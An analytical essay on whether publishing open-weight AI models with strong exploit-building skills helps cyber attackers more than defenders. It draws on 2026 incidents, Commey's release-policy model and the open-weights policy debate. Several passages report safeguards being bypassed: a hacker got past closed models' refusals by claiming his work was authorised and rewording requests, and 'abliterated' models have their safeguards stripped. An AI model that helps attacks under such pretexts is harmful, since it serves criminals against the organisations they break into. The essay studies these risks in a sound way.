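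A count of exploited flaws is closer to a measure of harm. CISA added 245 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, equal to about 0.5% of the CVEs published that year. Between 20 and 28 October 2026 it added at least nine: four in Plex, two in PHP, one in Brotli, one in the Linux kernel and one in VMware's ESX. At the 2025 rate it would have added about six, so those nine days were busier than usual, but they are too short a period to establish a trend.

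CISA's listing dates can also be misleading, because CISA may list a flaw months after attackers used it. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that CISA listed the ESX flaw on 28 October, after the security company CrowdStrike described attacks on it. The latest attack CrowdStrike had seen was in early 2026, months before GLM-5.2 existed, so counting October's listings as a result of open-weight models would wrongly include this one.

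### Lambert's claim and his revision

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote around the start of October that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos by all measures, and that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with security incidents increasing gradually. He argued that the predictions of unprecedented damage were testable and were proving wrong.

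Black October followed within weeks. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it. He said he should have defined "fine" and now doubted it was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished technology companies having to work very hard from public infrastructure failing, and thought only the first had happened. He took reports that incident responders were strained as a sign that the system was working.

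Some critics told Lambert that nobody serious had predicted a disaster. He replied by quoting warnings made in April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the effects "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Lambert found the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable.

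Anthropic's wording is too cautious for one quiet month to refute. Wiblin's is bolder, but he was talking about April, and Lambert's test has a serious weakness here. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to fix software for almost five months. A calm September shows, at most, that publishing such a model was tolerable after that work. Wiblin was worried about an open-weight Mythos in April, which would have reached attackers and defenders on the same day. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2* had defended the restricted release as a way to fix important software before others had the same abilities.

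Lambert was also too quick to treat GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as equal. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit-building test, but it did much worse than the closed models in Irregular's long attack scenarios and Hacktron's PHP test. If GLM-5.3 is weaker in real attacks, its first weeks in public are weaker evidence about Mythos.

The argument that October proved him wrong has the same weakness. No one has shown that open-weight models were behind the five disclosures, and most of them would probably have happened even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3. Epoch's Firefox result is more relevant to his claim because it shows that an open-weight model can use fixes to develop attacks. Lambert replies that an attacker would still need to get victims to a malicious page.

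Mowshowitz disagrees with Lambert on different grounds. In a July section of *AI #179 Part 2* titled "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", he argues that no law can prevent catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model under any circumstances. That argument doesn't depend on what happened in September or October 2026, so the events of those months can't settle it.

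### Why the harm is hard to measure

Researchers can't observe what would have happened in 2026 if GLM-5.3 had stayed private, so the nearest substitute is to compare how soon attackers exploited similar flaws before and after its release. SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attackers began exploiting a GitLab flaw about two days after its disclosure in August, before the weights were out. Xakep's *Разработчики призвали срочно исправить критическую уязвимость в GitLab* (2026) reports that attempts on another GitLab flaw began within hours in September. For the flaw that GitLab fixed on 12 October, the earliest dated attack in Hacktron's account came eight days later. These three cases show no trend, and the flaws differed in how hard they were to exploit. A useful comparison would need hundreds of flaws, matched by difficulty, and a single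 definition of an attack.

Many victims don't know they have been attacked. On 24 October WIRED reported that the PHP Foundation had seen no successful use of the PHP flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*, the attackers were breaking into the firewalls on 23 and 24 October. The Foundation was presumably sincere, but it couldn't monitor other people's firewalls. Wiz later said it had seen no complete break-in in its own customers' data either. Nobody has published a count of the compromised Plex servers.

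Attacks can also go unreported for months. CrowdStrike's account of the ESX intrusions came out at least seven months after the latest one. If an equally careful group had used GLM-5.3 in September 2026, the public might not hear of it until spring 2027. Attackers also need time to build a harness around a new model and find hardware to run it on. Lambert's first test came after a month, so it was almost certain to find little, whether or not anyone was misusing the model.

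An exploit doesn't identify the model that helped to write it. Some of what investigators know comes from attackers' leaked files or conversations. Dream found the Taiwan attackers' archive online, but even that didn't identify the model. Trend Micro traced the breaches of six Mexican government bodies in December 2025 and January 2026 through leaked conversations with an AI agent. *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* (2026), from the security company Cisco Talos, advertises a podcast episode about attackers who leave prompt logs and agent settings behind. An attacker who runs a model locally and deletes the logs leaves much less to find. The known cases therefore probably over-represent careless attackers, and may make open-weight models look less useful to attackers than they are.

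Incident responders could reduce this uncertainty with little effort. An agent's settings usually include the address where it sends its requests, which shows whether the model ran on a company's service or on the attacker's own machine. If responders published this detail whenever they found it, others could at least count how often attackers relied on downloaded weights.

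## Whether releasing weights helps defenders more than attackers

Even a complete log wouldn't always show that an attacker needed an open-weight model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, after telling them the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past every refusal by rewording his request. An equally good open-weight model would have saved him some money but otherwise helped him little.

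Closed models refused the BOSSAI operator's attack requests, so the operator needed altered open-weight models. Hugging Face's investigators also got something from open weights that they couldn't get from a closed model that week.

A release should therefore be judged by its marginal effect, meaning what attackers and defenders can do with the weights that they couldn't have done otherwise. An attack carried out with GLM-5.3 counts against Z.ai's decision to release it only if the attacker couldn't have managed it with GLM-5.2 or a closed model. Likewise, a flaw that a maintainer finds with GLM-5.3 counts in favour of the decision only if the maintainer couldn't have found it with those models. GLM-5.3 mostly added skill at exploiting flaws, which attackers need and most defenders don't, so its release probably helped attackers, relative to defenders, more than GLM-5.2's did.

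### Commey's model of withholding

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses mathematically which release policy leaves society best off when a laboratory has a model useful for both attack and defence. Commey distinguishes three groups. If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the closed model's outputs, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. Defenders scattered across many organisations can also look for one, but usually have fewer resources. Opportunistic attackers mostly don't look, but more of them appear when a capable model is free and easy to get.

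The laboratory can keep access controlled, give chosen defenders a head start and then publish, publish with default safeguards, or publish with hardly any.

| Symbol | Meaning | Commey's illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| λS | Rate at which sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute | 0.95 a year, or about 1.05 years on average |
| λD | The same rate for defenders | 0.70 a year, or about 1.43 years on average |
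| ρ | Discount rate, which makes later years count for less | 0.35 a year |
| qS, qD | How much the model adds to each group's ability | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| μ | Rate at which chosen defenders turn early access into working protection | 2.5 a year |
| τ | Length of the head start | Up to 2 years |

If the laboratory withholds the model, a group's expected use of a substitute, with later years discounted, is λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ)). This increases with λ, which gives the paper's main result that withholding leaves sophisticated attackers with more use than defenders exactly when λS is larger than λD. At the illustrative rates, attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of use and defenders 1.90.

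A second formula, q × e^(−λt), gives what release adds to a group's expected ability t years ahead. A group that would probably have found a substitute by then gains little. After one year, release adds about 0.43 to the sophisticated attackers and 0.47 to the defenders, even though the attackers find the model more useful. Commey also shows that this order can easily reverse. If attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, release adds 0.68 to them and 0.61 to defenders.

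Neither formula shows that release is the better policy, because both leave out opportunists and the drawback of being unable to take weights back. Commey adds these, along with benefits such as privacy and competition, and then tries 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publishing with safeguards comes out best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with hardly any safeguards in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, publishing with safeguards leads controlled access by only 33.4% to 32.3%. The amount of opportunistic misuse has a particularly strong effect. Controlled access comes out best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest.

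Nobody has measured the inputs. Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute
- how long defenders take, and at what cost
- how long defenders need to turn access into protection that is actually running
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defensive work wider access would bring, and how the cost of protecting compares with the cost of attacking
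- how often a closed developer's controls block honest defenders, and for how long

Published figures on the release lag measure how long it takes for an equally capable open-weight model to appear. They don't fill the first gap, because a spy agency may have stolen or built a model that capable long before then.

Commey's model assumes that each group searches independently. This weakness matters a lot for open weights, because the most likely substitute for a withheld AI model is another developer's open-weight release, which reaches everybody on the same day. Commey acknowledges excluding such common shocks. Given AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, the average waits of more than a year in the table look too long for anyone who can run a large AI model.

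The paper's formula for a head start is easier to apply. The chance that a typical defender given the head start has protection running before publication and before attackers find a substitute is μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)). With the illustrative rates, that chance is about 9% for a 14-day wait like Z.ai's and about 54% for the 143 days between the launch of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. The rates are guesses, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the formula shows that a short wait does very little unless defenders can act within days.

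### Six months of delay

A simpler calculation, which is not in Commey's paper, shows which groups wait longest when a developer withholds a model. Suppose the developer withholds it for T months and a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ a month. The group waits until it finds one or the T months end, whichever comes first, so its average wait is (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λ months.

| Model withheld for | Average wait of a group that needs 1 month to find a substitute | Average wait of a group that needs 12 months |
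|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.4 months | 0.5 months |
| 6 months | 1.0 months | 4.7 months |
| 24 months | 1.0 months | 10.4 months |

A very short delay in releasing weights affects the two groups almost equally, because few members of either have time to find anything. After a few months the fast group has its substitute, and further delay harms almost only the slow group. A six-month delay is realistic, because by then an open-weight developer will probably have published an equally capable model, whatever the closed developer intended.

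The fast group might be a foreign intelligence service. The slow group includes Tarn's two volunteers and a hospital's IT department, but also a small-time criminal who can't steal weights or train a model. Withholding the weights deprives the volunteers of 4.7 months of protection and the criminal of 4.7 months of easier crime. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends mainly on which loss is larger.

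Suppose, with invented figures, that a month's use of the model lets small defenders prevent $10 million of damage, small criminals cause $8 million and sophisticated attackers cause $6 million. Withholding the weights for six months gives up $47.2 million of protection and avoids $43.8 million of damage, so release is slightly better. If small criminals would cause $9 million a month, withholding avoids $48.5 million of damage and is slightly better. No one can estimate damage from cybercrime closely enough to tell these two cases apart.

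Publishing weights doesn't give everyone immediate use of a model. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital can't use it until a host offers it. Small-scale criminals also have to wait for a host, though they may be less selective about which one they use.

### The case for release

In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration had been considering action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July about two dozen companies and organisations (AI News, 2026) published a letter urging American policymakers not to ban open weights. Microsoft organised the letter (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). More than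 270 had signed by 3 August, including Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about economics: cheaper access, more competition and less dependence on one supplier. On security, it mainly argues that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to those attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws.

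The first claim, that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', is hard to dispute, because a tester with a weaker model will miss flaws the attacker finds. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) go further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that defenders should build AI agents that attack the defenders' own systems, to learn which flaws criminals would use. But they would keep those agents in audited test networks and give everyone else versions that can only defend. So one can accept that defenders need equal tools without wanting the weights published. A developer can supply equal tools through early access, although that leaves out people it doesn't know or doesn't choose, such as Tarn's volunteers.

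Most defenders also never search code for flaws. The web shop is safe from the flaw once its owner installs Tarn's fix, and giving the owner a better model would do little to speed that up. The argument for equal tools applies to the minority of defenders who look for flaws, test networks or investigate break-ins.

Supporters of release also argue that restriction fails. Zhuo and colleagues point out that closed models can leak, and that others can copy them or build their own. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to work on securing systems instead. Commey argues that if a hostile state already has an equal model, withholding another one takes a tool away from defenders without hindering that state.

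*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives a good precedent for the leak argument. The US National Security Agency knew of a Windows exploit called EternalBlue for years and told nobody. Hackers obtained and leaked it, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, causing more than $4 billion in losses. But secrecy had kept the exploit from ordinary criminals for years, and the agency was able to warn Microsoft, which released a fix two months before WannaCry. Restriction eventually failed, but the delay still had some value, and it would have had more if the agency had used the time to get the flaw fixed.

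A restriction can also stop some people even if others get past it. The hacker in Addis Ababa got past the closed models' safeguards with a cover story, but the BOSSAI operator never got past them. The hacker's success alone therefore doesn't show that restriction is useless.

The letter's other security claim relies on a comparison with open-source software, where anyone can read the code and more readers find more mistakes. The comparison works well for weaknesses in the model itself, as OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss showed, though the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version. More people with capable models will certainly find more flaws in ordinary software too. Commey gives a reason to value variety as well as numbers: independent maintainers know code, languages and local systems that further copies of one company's process would never reach.

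However, the letter treats finding and fixing flaws as one step, when finding them is currently much faster. Only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November had a known patch. Releasing weights helps defenders if it mostly brings in people who write and test fixes, but if it mostly brings in people who send reports, maintainers get a longer queue and attackers will also know about some of the unfixed flaws.

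### The case against

Defenders can benefit more than attackers when both sides put more effort into finding flaws, even though an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw and the defender has to deal with all of them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe show why in a 2019 paper, which Murphy and Stone summarise. A given piece of software has a limited number of flaws. When both sides put in little effort, more effort helps attackers, because the flaw they find is probably one the defender missed. When both already put in a great deal, more effort helps defenders, because they start to run out of flaws to fix.

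Suppose that Tarn has ten flaws, that attackers and maintainers are equally likely to find any one of them, and that they search independently.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers have at least one flaw the maintainers missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Giving both sides a better model makes Tarn much less safe at first and much safer in the end. It is hard to know where on the table a real project stands. Semgrep's repeated scans missed most of a codebase's known flaws, which suggests that many projects are still in the upper half, where better searching by both sides helps attackers.

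The example favours attackers in one way. Maintainers who run the same model as the attackers will tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer for attackers to use, which is an argument for letting maintainers have whatever attackers have. The example also favours defenders, because real software keeps changing. Murphy and Stone note that new features bring new flaws and that even security fixes sometimes do. The table also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the maintainers find it.

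The letter concedes that nobody can recall weights once they are public, and says that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Users can also remove any safeguards in the model. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed on Hugging Face under the word "abliterated", and Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told it that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Commey replies that removable safeguards can still put off casual misusers, and assumes that they deter 62% of that misuse. This looks optimistic when people can find an unrestricted copy with a simple search. Some models don't need altering. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped testers from the British and American institutes build exploits without refusing.

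The effect of a single release is a poor guide to policy, because each developer can point to another's upcoming model. If another developer will publish an equal model in five months, releasing now only brings forward by five months something that nobody could have recalled either. Supporters of release can fairly argue that this makes irreversibility matter less in one developer's choice, but every developer can make the same argument. Z.ai could have pointed in August to Moonshot's next model, and Moonshot could point in November to GLM-5.3. Each release then seems to add almost nothing, while together they make strong exploit-building models available to everyone. A rule that binds all the developers has a much larger marginal effect than one company's restraint, but it would have to bind companies in both China and the United States.

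### Organisations that patch late

The most serious objection to release is that fixes reach users slowly. Murphy and Stone explain that this may not improve by itself, because "trailing-edge organisations" run old software, have few or no security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in security during the previous year.

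The 32% figure overstates the problem a little, because some of the 68% of businesses without a written policy probably stay up to date through automatic updates. The figure also doesn't measure how many businesses have a policy and don't follow it.

On 6 March 2017 Apache announced a flaw in Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. The American government alerted Equifax, a credit agency, which warned its staff and patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Chinese state hackers began their attack on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the attack. An earlier audit had found eight problems with how Equifax handled updates, and recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory of its systems.

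The failure at Equifax was not caused by a lack of models. A better model might have found the forgotten application if someone there had run it on the right network.

Murphy and Stone argue that neglecting security used to be a tolerable risk. Skilled attackers were scarce and chose profitable targets, so a dull company with poor security usually escaped. Cheap AI makes less profitable targets worth attacking. Suppose one in every 100 attempts to break into a small clinic earns a criminal $5,000, an average of $50 an attempt. If each attempt takes three hours of skilled work, it isn't worth the criminal's time. If a model can make each attempt for $2, it is worth trying every clinic on the internet.

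Closed models also lower the cost of attacks, as they did when 14 companies were hacked from Addis Ababa. But open-weight models can be far cheaper, as AISI's network tests showed, and their developers can't stop an attacker by closing an account. For an attacker who can try thousands of careless targets, a model's price may matter more than its skill. It is easy to miss this part of the marginal effect by looking only at whether an open-weight model has matched the best closed one.

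If these organisations' email, website and payments run on a large provider's systems, the provider installs the fixes. Murphy and Stone accept that this gives some protection, but point out that many such firms also run their own old software. They expect companies to invest in security mainly after an attack has hurt them, as Equifax did.

Their 2025 forecast only partly fits the attacks recorded since then. The Plex break-ins, which happened more than two months after the fix, are the kind of attack they predicted. But nobody has yet shown that open weights caused a large rise in attacks on neglected small firms.

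In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) similarly judge that the net short-term effect of attacking agents in general favours attackers, though the same technology may make defence available to more people in the long run. They also recall an older argument about whether people who find flaws should publish them at once, to force suppliers to act, or warn the supplier privately first. Coordinated disclosure became the usual compromise, but it works because the finder can hold back the details until a fix exists. There is no equivalent point at which it becomes safe to publish a model that can find thousands of unknown flaws.

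### What officials and commentators want done

On 22 June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expect AI to improve defence "over time", but say that it already speeds up attacks and that the change will take months, not years. According to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*, they ask organisations to patch faster, strengthen access controls and prepare for incidents. Uren infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep strong models from attackers. That may be right, but the advice would be just as sensible if they thought restriction was working, since closed models help attackers too.

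AISI has mostly confined itself to measurement. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind closed ones. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded from its July comparison that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. This assumes that defenders can use the closed model, or at least learn from it, in the months before an open-weight model matches it.

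Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the July letter in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied ever wanting a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would be pointless, because the people he worries about are not legitimate American businesses. He wants the United States to keep powerful chips from China and to stop large-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

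Amodei rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". His example was biology, where making a dangerous virus might become quick while vaccinating the world would still take years. Software is a less clear case, because once a maintainer has written a fix, copying it takes almost no effort, and a good provider can install it on thousands of machines in a day. But patches are installed later than they should be, which makes software somewhat more like biology.

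He would leave the question to testing. Tests before release can measure how well a model builds exploits, even after someone retrains it, but not how fast the owners of a million old servers will install a fix, which may matter just as much. An open-weight developer also can't promise that its safeguards will stay in place after people download the model, so a strict test could in effect ban strong open-weight models.

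In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten the month after the letter, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, so Amodei's praise for harmless ones settled little. Alexander is neutral on open weights. He likes the idea that people could own their AI instead of renting it on a company's terms, but he doubts that it can last. He expects governments to panic and ban open weights after criminals use them to do billions of dollars of damage. Since the ban would come long before the internet collapsed, he would rather let defenders try than spend political effort on a ban now, though he would be shocked if the defenders succeeded.

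This argument depends on a ban working after the damage is done. A ban could stop the next release and would keep law-abiding companies from using the models, but every copy already downloaded would still run. The argument also depends on people recognising that open weights caused the damage. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, so the first serious harm from open weights may look like an unusually bad year for ordinary hacking, with nothing in particular for a government to ban. Alexander is more convincing when he argues that an early ban is unlikely to pass, and the list of companies that signed the letter supports him.

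### Who profits from each answer

Nvidia sells the processors that everyone needs to run their own models. Microsoft rents out computers for open models and sells access to closed ones, so it earns money either way. For such reasons, The State of AI described the signatories as a coalition of interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend although they sell mostly closed models. Both also publish some open-weight ones. By mid-August, OpenAI's president was warning that open-weight models with strong security skills would speed up attacks. This suggests that signing committed OpenAI to rather little, though it doesn't contradict the letter, which admits "real and distinct risks".

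Anthropic sells closed models and is the best-known company that didn't sign. Amodei says he has never aimed to protect American companies from competition, but the measures he does support, on chips and distillation, would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Commey treats these interests as part of the problem. Controlled access protects a developer's subscriptions and its data about users whether or not it makes anybody safer, so a closed developer may withhold more than it should. An open developer may publish too much, because releasing weights can undercut a rival's product or make its own model the standard, while other people bear the harm from any misuse. A developer's own choice is therefore weak evidence about which policy is better for everyone else.

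Two statements deserve more trust because they go against the interests of the people who made them. The signatories of a letter in favour of open weights wrote that nobody can control the weights after release. The head of a company that would gain from a ban on Chinese models wrote that a ban would do nothing about the dangers that worry him. Neither gave figures on whether open weights help defenders more than attackers.
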